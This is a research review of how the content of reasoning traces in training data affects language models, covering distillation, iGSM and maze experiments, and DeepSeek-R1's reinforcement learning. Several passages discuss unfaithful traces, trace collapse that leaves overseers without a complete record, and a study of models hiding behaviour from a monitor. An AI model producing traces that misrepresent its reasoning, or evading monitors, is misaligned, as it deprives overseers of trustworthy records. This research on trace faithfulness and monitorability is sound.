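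A trace can also continue too long. In *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied correct solutions in which the checking and exploring continue after the answer is adequately supported. They had a language model delete this last part and change nothing else. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 36.3% on three mathematics benchmarks after training on one teacher's original traces and 45.7% after training on the shortened versions. With a second teacher's traces, the scores were 41.1% and 49.8%.

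Shorter demonstrations alone do not explain the gain. The team trained a small model to predict where to cut, and using it to cut the second teacher's traces gave a score of 49.3%. Cutting a similar amount from the end without regard to the argument gave 29.0%, presumably because many of those cuts removed steps the answer needed.

The benefit was much less clear for a stronger student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Its average score rose from 81.4% to 83.5% with the first teacher's shortened traces, but its MATH-500 score fell. The rise came almost entirely from AMC 2023, where it solved three more of the 40 problems. For the weaker student, the advantage of shortened traces persisted through 40 steps of later reinforcement learning.

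These results are consistent with the loss function, which weights each token in a tenth, unnecessary check as heavily as each token in a step that matters. A model that imitates such checks learns to keep going after it has a good answer, and the Llama model trained on unedited traces did write responses about twice as long.

### Different teachers on the same problems

Correct solutions to identical problems can have very different effects. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected solutions to about 500,000 mathematics problems from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and from gpt-oss-120b, and kept only those with correct answers. They trained four models on each set. The students of gpt-oss-120b scored higher on average over five benchmarks in every case:

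| Student | Trained on DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Trained on gpt-oss-120b (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The gap persisted when the team trained two of the students for longer and when they allowed three of them to give longer responses. DeepSeek-R1 often turned to a new idea before developing the last one, while gpt-oss-120b tended to follow a line of deduction further. The students learned these patterns, and those trained on DeepSeek-R1 often got stuck in unproductive branches. Removing the most frequently branching traces from the DeepSeek-R1 data raised its students' average by up to 3.6 points. Since the remaining solutions all came from DeepSeek-R1, this result is better evidence than a comparison of teachers that reasoning patterns in demonstrations affect answers.

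Li, Xi and colleagues also deleted steps at random from both sets of traces. Models trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces became much worse, whereas those trained on DeepSeek-R1's became only slightly worse and sometimes improved. The harm from missing steps therefore depends on how much the remaining steps rely on them, which varies with the model that wrote the trace. A finding that deleting steps from QwQ's solutions harms the student may not hold for another teacher's solutions.

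Another explanation for differences between teachers is that students learn best from text resembling their own. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model's own traces were better training data than those of the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Chandra and colleagues tested the idea by having a model paraphrase human solutions to MATH problems without adding detail. The paraphrases were slightly more predictable to the student, and the best MATH-500 score rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. The paraphrases were meant to keep the mathematics the same, so the wording alone probably made a difference.

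However, the predictability of a teacher's solutions is not a reliable guide to how well the student will perform. In the comparison by Li, Xi and colleagues, the DeepSeek-R1 solutions were far easier to fit, with a final training loss of 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6, but they produced the weaker students. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) compared students of three teachers and found instead that the teacher whose solutions gave the lowest loss produced the best student. A low average loss can simply mean that a trace contains many routine tokens. Li, Xi and colleagues report that most of the remaining loss was on a small set of words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "Perhaps" or "Thus", and that these words were about equally hard to predict in both teachers' solutions.

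Solutions written by people have worked surprisingly badly as demonstrations. Du and colleagues asked experienced competition mathematicians to solve the 50 problems used in their QwQ experiment and to record their thinking in detail. The solutions were nearly as long as QwQ's. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 5.5% after training on the human solutions, compared with 19.3% after training on QwQ's. When the model was shown 20 QwQ solutions in its prompt, without training, it averaged 5.4%.

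The volunteers revised their work three times, first adding headings such as "But wait...", then working through simpler special cases, and finally putting the steps in the order in which someone might discover them. None of the revisions helped, and the scores stayed between 3.9% and 5.0%. Having a language model edit the last version raised the score to at most 10.0%.

The result shows that a correct solution with an explicit record of false starts is not enough, and that adding the outward signs of reflection does not reproduce whatever made QwQ's traces effective. Du and colleagues suggest that the human solutions varied too much in style for a model to learn from only 50 of them. Familiarity may also have contributed, because QwQ and the student both belong to the Qwen family. The result therefore does not show that human reasoning is a poor model for machines. Chandra and colleagues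 also found human solutions less effective than model-written ones on easier problems. Gemma-2-2B reached 29% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, after training on human solutions, and 40% after training on a larger model's solutions that reached wrong answers.

### Demonstrations with no trace

Many fine-tuning datasets contain answers without a separate reasoning trace. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (*Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, 2026) took four models that normally write a trace before answering and fine-tuned them on chemistry questions whose responses had no trace. They then checked whether each new response contained a complete trace, but not whether its steps were correct.

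Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped writing complete traces on chemistry questions, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. The demonstrations had contained short explanations before the answers, so the models may have moved some of their reasoning into the visible response. Even so, anyone who relied on the trace to check the model's work no longer had a complete one.

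The habit also weakened on problems unlike the training data. After the chemistry training, Qwen3-8B in its default format wrote a complete trace for only 60% of GSM8K problems. It solved 80% of all the problems and 98% of those for which it wrote a trace. Twist and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could still reason well but did so less often. But the 98% may be partly a selection effect if the model tended to write traces for easier problems.

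The results depended heavily on whether the demonstrations represented a missing trace with an empty pair of markers or left the markers out. Llama-R1-8B, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, kept complete traces for 71% of chemistry questions when trained with empty markers and for none when trained without them. For Qwen3-8B, leaving the markers out did less damage on GSM8K. When Twist and colleagues kept the empty markers but excluded them from the loss, most of the models retained many more of their traces, because training no longer rewarded them for leaving the space empty. Demonstrations can thus remove a form of reasoning even when nobody intends it.

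### Right answers after wrong steps

Most of the experiments with wrong solutions changed both the steps and the final answer. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, kept every final answer correct and changed only the trace. Each question came with a passage containing the answer. Each trace named the question type and quoted the relevant fact, and a program could check both. The wrong traces named the wrong question type and quoted an irrelevant fact.

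A Llama model trained on wrong traces was asked where Morus Hasratyan worked while also employed by Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. According to the passage, Hasratyan worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The model's trace identified a fact about a Royal Air Force college in 1959 as the one needed, but the model correctly answered with the museum. It cannot have derived the museum from that fact, so it must have used a different procedure from the one in its trace.

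The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions: CoTemp QA (events that overlap in time), MARCO (questions from real web searches) and bAbI (simple reading puzzles).

| Questions and student | No trace | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
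| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct steps in the demonstrations had no consistent effect on the answers. Models trained on correct traces gave better answers than those trained on wrong ones in three of the six comparisons and worse answers in the other three. On CoTemp QA, the larger Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with correct traces (82.0% against 79.3%), while the smaller models did better with wrong ones.

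The students did not always imitate the false steps. On CoTemp QA, those trained on wrong traces quoted the right fact in 57% and 74% of responses, even though their demonstrations never did. On bAbI, they never quoted the right fact. Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether correct traces were associated with correct answers in the students trained on wrong traces. They found no significant association and concluded that the two were independent, but the test may have missed an association.

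The main limitation is that these tasks barely need a trace. In most of the comparisons, a student trained on answers alone roughly matched or beat one trained on correct traces, which suggests that it could find the answer in the passage without writing any steps. A false step does little harm if the model does not use it. In a long calculation, however, a model may have to read earlier results from its own trace, and errors can then badly affect the answer, as the collapse after training on fully random digits shows. Bhambri and colleagues point to companion experiments with mazes, in which models trained from scratch on mismatched traces also kept much of their accuracy.

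In the same study, 100 people rated different kinds of trace, with 25 people seeing each kind. Students trained on DeepSeek-R1's long traces were the most accurate in nearly every case, but people found those traces the hardest to follow. When asked whether the reasoning helped them understand the model's conclusion, participants gave those traces 3.3 out of 5, compared with 4.9 for the correct two-part traces.

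## Small models trained on steps that can be checked

Fine-tuning experiments usually leave some doubt about what a model learned from its demonstrations and what it already knew, such as the arithmetic it could still do after training on partly random digits.

If a small network starts from random parameters and a program generates all its training problems, researchers know everything the network has seen and can make sure that no test problem shares its structure with a training problem. The program can also check every line the network writes, because it can compute the correct steps. For ordinary mathematical prose, a person or another language model has to judge the steps, and both make mistakes.

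### Organs in a salt marsh

The best-known generator of this kind is iGSM, which Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Physics of Language Models*. It can produce an unlimited number of word problems structured like school mathematics. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a problem about manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

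All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23, so that numbers stay small. The demonstration defines one quantity per sentence and gives each a letter:

- ilea per manatee: w = 18
- manatees per marsh: A = 3 + 18 = 21
- salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21
- organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16
- organs per marsh: z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14

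The problem never mentions the last two quantities before the question. A model has to learn from other examples that ilea and salivary glands are organs, and it has to leave out the walruses.

The generator stores each problem as a dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from each quantity to every quantity that depends on it directly. A checking program compares a model's trace with this graph. It accepts the trace only if every line parses, every letter is defined before it is used, every quantity is calculated from exactly the inputs in the graph, the arithmetic is right, and the trace ends with the quantity in the question. For example, a trace fails if it calculates the organs per manatee as A + w instead of Q + w, even though A and Q are both 21. But the program does not check which operations combine the inputs, so a trace can occasionally pass with a wrong answer.

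### The claim that models learn to plan

Ye and colleagues trained models with a slightly modified GPT-2 design on problems of up to 15 operations (the manatee problem has five). At 15 operations, the generator can produce at least 7 billion solution patterns, not counting variations in names and numbers. The test problems used patterns absent from training, so the models could not have succeeded by memorising templates.

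The models also solved longer problems than any they had trained on. At 23 operations, 77% of their solutions were correct in every step. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned a reasoning skill. They also claim that the models plan, because the solutions almost never included an unnecessary quantity. If a problem gives X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2 and asks for Y, the shortest solution skips E. To skip E reliably, a model seemingly has to determine which quantities it needs before it starts writing.

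To test this, the team trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a probe identified whether a given quantity was necessary with 99.8% accuracy on 15-operation problems and about 95% on 23-operation ones. Probes could also identify which quantities depended on which others, including quantities that the question did not need and that no demonstration would have calculated. When a model wrote an unnecessary quantity, the probe had usually classified it as necessary, so the error seems to have been present before the model began writing.

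The demonstrations listed the necessary steps in a workable order but gave no reason for choosing them. If the models learned to plan, they learned a part of the procedure that the demonstrations left out.

### Swapped, shuffled and missing traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on Ye and colleagues' problems, altering the traces for some of them. The training problems had up to 15 operations, and each model was tested on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty. Some models trained on the correct traces, and one trained on answers alone. In the "swapped" model's training data, each problem was followed by an unrelated problem's trace and then its own correct answer. For the "shuffled" models, the researchers scrambled the tokens in the opening sentences of each correct trace into one unreadable block and left the later sentences intact.

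The table gives the percentage of correct answers, regardless of the trace. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because a zero stays zero through every later multiplication.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
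| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The swapped model answered 81.7% of problems correctly in distribution, although every trace it wrote belonged to some other problem. Asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, all equal to zero, and then gave the right answer, 11. The irrelevant traces did not help, since the model that wrote no trace did better, at 87.6%. The swapped model's accuracy is therefore not good evidence that the content of a trace hardly matters. The model copied the form of its demonstrations perfectly but found the answers by some route that did not use the trace's content.

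That route works only for short problems, which make up most of the in-distribution test. Without a trace, the model solved 98% of five-operation problems, 58% of ten-operation problems and 25% of fifteen-operation problems. The network can apparently carry out a few operations internally before writing the answer. For longer problems, it has to write down intermediate results, and those results have to be for the right problem. Correct traces raised accuracy on fifteen-operation problems from 25% to 99%.

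The same limit may explain the shuffled models. In a 15-operation problem, shuffling the first 10% of sentences scrambles only a step or two, which the network can manage without writing. Shuffling 30% scrambles more steps than it can always handle, and accuracy falls to 75%, still three times the score with no trace. (The labels understate the damage to short solutions, because the researchers always scrambled whole sentences. The "10%" version scrambled 21% of all tokens.)

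One trace from the 30% model shows how this can work. It opens with a meaningless string of market names, equals signs and repeated letters. The first readable step then uses B as 13, and a later one uses K as 22. Both values are correct, but the readable steps never define B or K. The model had worked them out in or before the meaningless string, and it went on to reach the right answer. The checker rejects this trace, as it rejects every trace from the shuffled models, but the readable steps at the end still help compute the answer.

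### Right answers from invalid traces

Even the models trained only on correct traces sometimes reached a correct answer through an invalid trace. This was rare on problems like those in training but common on longer ones. Among correct answers, the share with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Training for twice as long made little difference.

About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations would pass a check of their grammar and arithmetic. Their errors, usually a step that uses the wrong quantity, can be found only by comparing the trace with the problem.

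The full counts at 23 operations suggest that the answers still came out right mostly by luck. In 377 of the 750 cases, a step used the wrong inputs. In 234 of these the mistake did not change the value, as when two quantities happened to be equal, and in another 119 a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. One trace used the cell count of the wrong organ for a cheetah, but the cheetah had none of the right organ, so the product was zero either way. Most of the other 373 traces did not parse, some because of an error as small as a capital letter in place of a lower-case one.

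In these cases, the error was usually harmless, so the answer could still have come from the trace. That was not possible for the fine-tuned model that named an Armenian museum after quoting a fact about a Royal Air Force college. Validity also remained a good predictor of correctness. At 23 operations, 94% of valid traces led to a correct answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones.

The decline on longer problems still helps show which procedure the model learned. A model that had learned the full procedure for choosing inputs would apply it as well at the twentieth step as at the fifth, but this one chose inputs reliably only up to about the length of its demonstrations, and did increasingly worse beyond that. The exact rates are uncertain because two runs of the same training recipe differed by ten points in accuracy at 23 operations, and both fell well short of the results that Ye and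 colleagues reported.

### Whether short solutions show planning

Every demonstration in iGSM leaves out unnecessary quantities, so a model could write short solutions because it has worked out which quantities are needed or because it has seen only short solutions. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces that calculate every quantity in the problem. On problems requiring 15 operations, the model included an average of 2.45 unnecessary quantities per trace, out of 2.66 available. Only 40% of its traces had no unnecessary quantities, and almost all of those were for problems that contained none. The model trained on the standard demonstrations left out all unnecessary quantities in 99.9% of its traces.

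The demonstrations thus determined whether the model left anything out, but had little effect on its ability to solve the problems. The model trained on full traces was less accurate on problems with 15 operations (86.5% versus 98.8%) but more accurate on those with 23 (68.7% versus 58.0%), perhaps because its training traces were longer.

When 10% of the training traces were minimal and 90% were full, about three quarters of the model's own traces were minimal. Many of those problems had nothing to omit, but even when there was something to omit, the model omitted all of it more than half the time. A model that always writes its most probable token will not necessarily reproduce the mixture it was trained on.

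The questions create another ambiguity. Every training question asks for the quantity at the end of the dependency graph, which no other quantity depends on, such as the number of organs per marsh in the manatee problem. So "calculate what the question needs" and "calculate everything that leads to the end" give identical solutions to all these problems, just as carrying and dropping the carry give the same answers to sums without carries.

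Asking a different question about the same text separates the two. If the question is how many salivary glands a manatee has, the organ counts become unnecessary, but a model that follows the chain to its original end will still calculate them. On problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct solutions that included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% when the question changed. With more irrelevant sentences in the text, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities the model calculated were on the chain to the original end, although such quantities made up at most 28% of those available.

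Puduppully and colleagues conclude that minimality in iGSM is "a property of how the questions are posed" and not good evidence of planning. The results support their doubt about minimality as evidence, but also show that the model usually did respond to the question. It gave a correct answer with no unnecessary steps to about 84% of re-asked problems, or 69% when the text had more to ignore, whereas a model that always worked through to the end would have added steps to nearly all of them. The model seems to have learned mostly to select what the question needs, while keeping some habit of completing the usual chain. Ye and colleagues had also found extra steps on re-asked questions and attributed them to errors in planning. Their probe results still stand, since Puduppully and colleagues examined only what a reader can infer from the traces.

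### Search traces in mazes

In mazes, irrelevant traces had a very different effect. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained networks of about 380 million parameters to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. The demonstrations were records of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored. For each cell n it calculates

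f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls. It explores the cell with the lowest total, adds that cell's neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. The trace has a "create" entry for each cell added and a "close" entry for each cell explored, so a program can replay it and find the first illegal move.

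One set of training mazes consisted of corridors without loops, generated by Wilson's algorithm. Another had walls scattered at random. The researchers tested each network on both types and on cave-like mazes that neither was trained on. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved.

| Training mazes | Traces | Wilson mazes | Scattered walls | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
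| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 0.2 | 11.7 |
| Scattered walls | Correct | 40.8 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Scattered walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

Training on swapped traces, which record a search of a different maze, worked at least as well as training on correct ones for Wilson mazes and far better for mazes with scattered walls. The scattered-wall result held when the team repeated the training from a different random start. Unlike in iGSM, training on irrelevant traces worked much better than training on no traces.

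A swapped trace does not show where the walls are, so it must help through something other than its content. Writing a long trace gives the network many more positions at which to compute before it outputs a path. Training on traces also gives it far more maze-related text to learn from than training on paths alone. Some independent evidence supports the first explanation. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable trace. Puduppully and colleagues add that the dots worked on a task whose parts a network can do in parallel, but did not seem to replace a trace whose steps depend on one another.

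That distinction may also explain why mazes and iGSM gave such different results. The unfamiliar mazes had new layouts but the same grid size. The harder iGSM problems required more operations in sequence, each using an earlier result, and an irrelevant trace provides nowhere to store those results.

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the searches written out in English. They describe the results as largely consistent with their other results, but swapped traces no longer had an advantage over no trace. The model solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes after training on paths alone, 98.0% with swapped traces and 100% with correct ones. On mazes with longer corridors, it solved 99.3% with correct traces, 78.2% with paths alone and 76.6% with swapped traces. On caves, training on paths alone did best.

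The small networks trained on correct traces usually searched validly on familiar mazes, but their results on other mazes suggest that they had not learned A* itself. On Wilson mazes, 98% of the correct paths followed a valid search. In a separate experiment, a network was trained on searches of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, its accuracy fell from 68% to 16%, and barely half of its correct paths came with a valid trace. The clearest test showed that a network trained on Wilson mazes had learned only to continue A* records for that kind of maze. When given grids in which the start and goal lay in open space, which A* solves almost immediately, it solved 5 out of 100 and often kept writing until it ran out of room.

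Later reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths did not fix this. For the network trained on correct traces of scattered-wall mazes, it raised accuracy on such mazes from 56% to 89% but lowered the share of valid traces from 81% to 43%.

Training on a mix of correct and swapped traces gave lower accuracy than training on either kind alone. As the researchers replaced more of the correct traces with swapped ones, accuracy fell and then recovered. They infer that a consistent pattern matters more than a meaningful one. But a network trained on a mixture has a specific difficulty, because its trace is sometimes a good guide to the path and sometimes useless.

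### How noise leads a model to ignore its own steps

A much simpler task isolates the same conflict. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained three-layer networks on chains of the form

a × b − c → d − c → o,

where d is the product of a and b, and all arithmetic is modulo 97. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 leads to 18 − 19 and then to 96. A network can get the answer from the written step, by subtracting c from d, or it can ignore the step and work out the whole expression from the problem. On clean data both methods are always right, so the demonstrations do not determine which one the network learns.

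The researchers then added two kinds of errors. With one probability they replaced a or b with a random number, and with another they replaced d. The final answer always came from the original numbers, so corrupting a or b makes the problem a less reliable guide to the answer, and corrupting d does this to the written step.

To find out which method a trained network used, the researchers changed d in its written step and checked whether the answer changed too. With clean data it did, which showed that the networks used the written step although nothing in the data required it. As errors in d became more common, the networks' use of the step hardly changed until the error rate reached a threshold, where they abruptly switched to ignoring it. The threshold depended on how unreliable the problem itself was. Networks still used the step somewhat past the point where ignoring it would have predicted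 the answers slightly better.

Wang and colleagues attribute this inertia to a preference for simple rules, since d − c needs one operation and a × b − c needs two. They tested this with longer problems, (a + b) × c − d, where ignoring the written step means doing three operations at once. It then took more errors before the networks stopped using the written step. When they reversed the order of the two expressions in clean data, the networks still took the answer from the simpler one, so the preference did not depend on position.

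The switch can also happen during a single training run. With errors in 1% of problems and 10% of steps, a network first learned to use the written step, which gave the right answer about 90% of the time. Later it learned to ignore the step and reached about 99%. For a period in between, it spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers whenever the step and the problem disagreed. Wang and colleagues regard this as a basic form of self-checking. But a five-layer network made the switch without any visible rise in uncertainty, and the timing varied with the random seed.

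In this setting, what the network does with a demonstrated step depends on how reliable the step is, how hard the problem is to solve without it, and how long training lasts. The iGSM results are consistent with this. The networks ignored swapped traces, which are an extreme case of unreliable steps, but relied on correct traces of long problems, which are reliable and hard to solve without. However, the errors in all these experiments were random or irrelevant, so they don't show what a network would do with a false rule applied consistently.

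### Whether to read traces as thought

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, took part in the maze and iGSM studies. Drawing on work of this kind, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that researchers should stop treating a model's trace as a record of thinking. A person who says "aha" may be reporting a sudden insight, whereas a model that writes it was trained on text in which many people did, and the word changes the next token only by becoming part of the model's input. The paper also cites an experiment in which showing people a model's trace made them more likely to accept its wrong answers.

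In place of thought, they suggest that a trace is an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to make. If T is the task and PA the added text, the addition is useful when

P(the model solves T given T + PA) > P(the model solves T given T alone).

PA does not have to make sense to a person to meet this condition. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the process resembles mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. He described what models do as "approximate retrieval", which he placed between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

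Kambhampati and colleagues take a more moderate position than their paper's title suggests. They accept that traces improve answers and can sometimes have a meaning people can read, but they deny that a trace must have one or that users can depend on it. The results with swapped and shuffled traces support them on this. The same experiments count against the stronger claim that a trace's content is irrelevant, because on long iGSM problems only traces about the right problem helped.

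*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a middle view, in which the trace carries results from one round of computation to the next. On this account, the tokens store the state of a process and may not mean what they would in English. The shuffled block that somehow supplied B = 13 and K = 22 is a good example, since the model could use it even though a reader could not.

Others defend reading traces, arguing that hard problems force a model to write down what it needs. Emmons and colleagues, whose work Puduppully and colleagues discuss, found that models struggle to hide their behaviour from a monitor on tasks that require a trace. The swapped model's collapse on longer problems is consistent with this. But a trace that a model needs can still be wrong, and the share of wrong traces grew beyond 15 operations.

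Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave the bluntest reply, telling Quanta that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He dismissed some earlier critical results from Apple researchers as caused by a quirk in models that are now obsolete. Every researcher interviewed for the article accepted that findings about small, open models may not hold for the newest ones.

That caution applies especially to networks trained from scratch. They are trained on very few tasks, in one rigid format, and never on explanations of why a step is valid. A large pretrained model may be able to detect that a trace concerns the wrong problem, but nothing in these networks' training required them to. Qwen3-8B's results on mazes already show how much prior training can change the outcome. The largest models are hard to test in the same way because their traces are in ordinary language, which no program can fully check.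 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also withhold the raw traces of their reasoning models, so outside researchers can usually examine only summaries.

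## Reward after demonstrations, and reward without them

In nearly all the experiments described so far, training gave the model someone else's steps to reproduce. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers rewards the model only for whether its final answer is correct. A model that develops a sound procedure this way does not need demonstrations of it during reinforcement learning, though it may still depend on worked solutions in its pretraining text.

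### Scoring a group of attempts

A common algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a long report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out how it works. The model writes a group of G attempts at each question. A program gives attempt i a reward rᵢ, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group by calculating an *advantage*:

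Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. DeepSeek used groups of 16. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect.

The algorithm next adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It limits the credit it gives for changing an attempt's probability in a single update, and it penalises distance from a reference model. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed drift from the base model but set no overall limit on it.

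Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training makes an invalid step more probable when the attempt happens to succeed and a valid step less probable when the attempt fails. Over many attempts, steps that usually help should gain more probability than they lose.

If all 16 attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek's main run had 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. A method that the model uses once in a thousand attempts would appear about 5,300 times in such a run, even if training never made it more common. A method with a probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly never appear, so the algorithm could not reward it. However, rewarding one method can make a related one more likely, so a method that was too rare to appear at the start of training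 may appear later.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They skipped fine-tuning on reasoning demonstrations because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored. They argue that human traces are slow to collect and carry human biases, and that a model that copies them cannot easily surpass them. In the longer report, they add that human solutions often omit the reflection and checking that a model would benefit from seeing.

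R1-Zero's prompt specified only a reasoning process followed by an answer, each in its own pair of tags. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and the tags were in place. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

The traces became much longer, and the model checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often. A set of ten words associated with reflection, including "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. In one trace, the model stopped partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, wrote that it had reached "an aha moment", and started again from the original equation.

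Guo and colleagues present the sudden rise of "wait" as a sign that the model was developing by itself, but some of the late increase may be due to a change they made during training. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an attempt to about 65,000 tokens, and they credit this change with a jump in both length and accuracy.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also included a lot of mathematics and code, so the team believes that the base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data" and that this let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. R1-Zero therefore shows that a model can learn to write long, effective traces without a separate stage of demonstrations, but not that it could do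 so without demonstrations in pretraining.

### Why the final model used demonstrations

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the team first fine-tuned the base model on several thousand demonstrations made from the R1-Zero traces that were correct and readable. People rewrote some in a conversational style, another DeepSeek model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The team then applied reinforcement learning, a larger round of fine-tuning, and a second round of reinforcement learning.

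The table shows scores at several stages. CNMO 2024 is a Chinese mathematics competition, and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | CNMO 2024 (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
| Base model after the first demonstrations | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

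The demonstrations did little for competition mathematics. The model fine-tuned on them scored well below R1-Zero, which the team attributes to the small dataset, and even the final R1 did worse than R1-Zero on CNMO. The demonstrations did change how the model wrote. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, whereas R1 more often wrote "I". *DeepSeek-R1* describes the motive as mainly "product-driven", since users find a first-person train of thought more engaging. It also warns that this style may lead people to trust the model too much, because the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". R1's conversational manner is partly the work of DeepSeek's annotators, so it is not reliable evidence that the model reasons like a human.

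### Habits a base model brings to training

The same reward can affect base models very differently. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, the number puzzle also used in the fine-tuning experiments. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32 can write (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The two models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of training with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, Qwen solved about 60% of puzzles and Llama about 30%.

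Before this training, Qwen already checked results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama. To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown traces written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. Fine-tuning Llama on empty traces, or on traces of the same length filled with placeholder tokens, left its score at about 30% to 35%, so extra length alone did not help.

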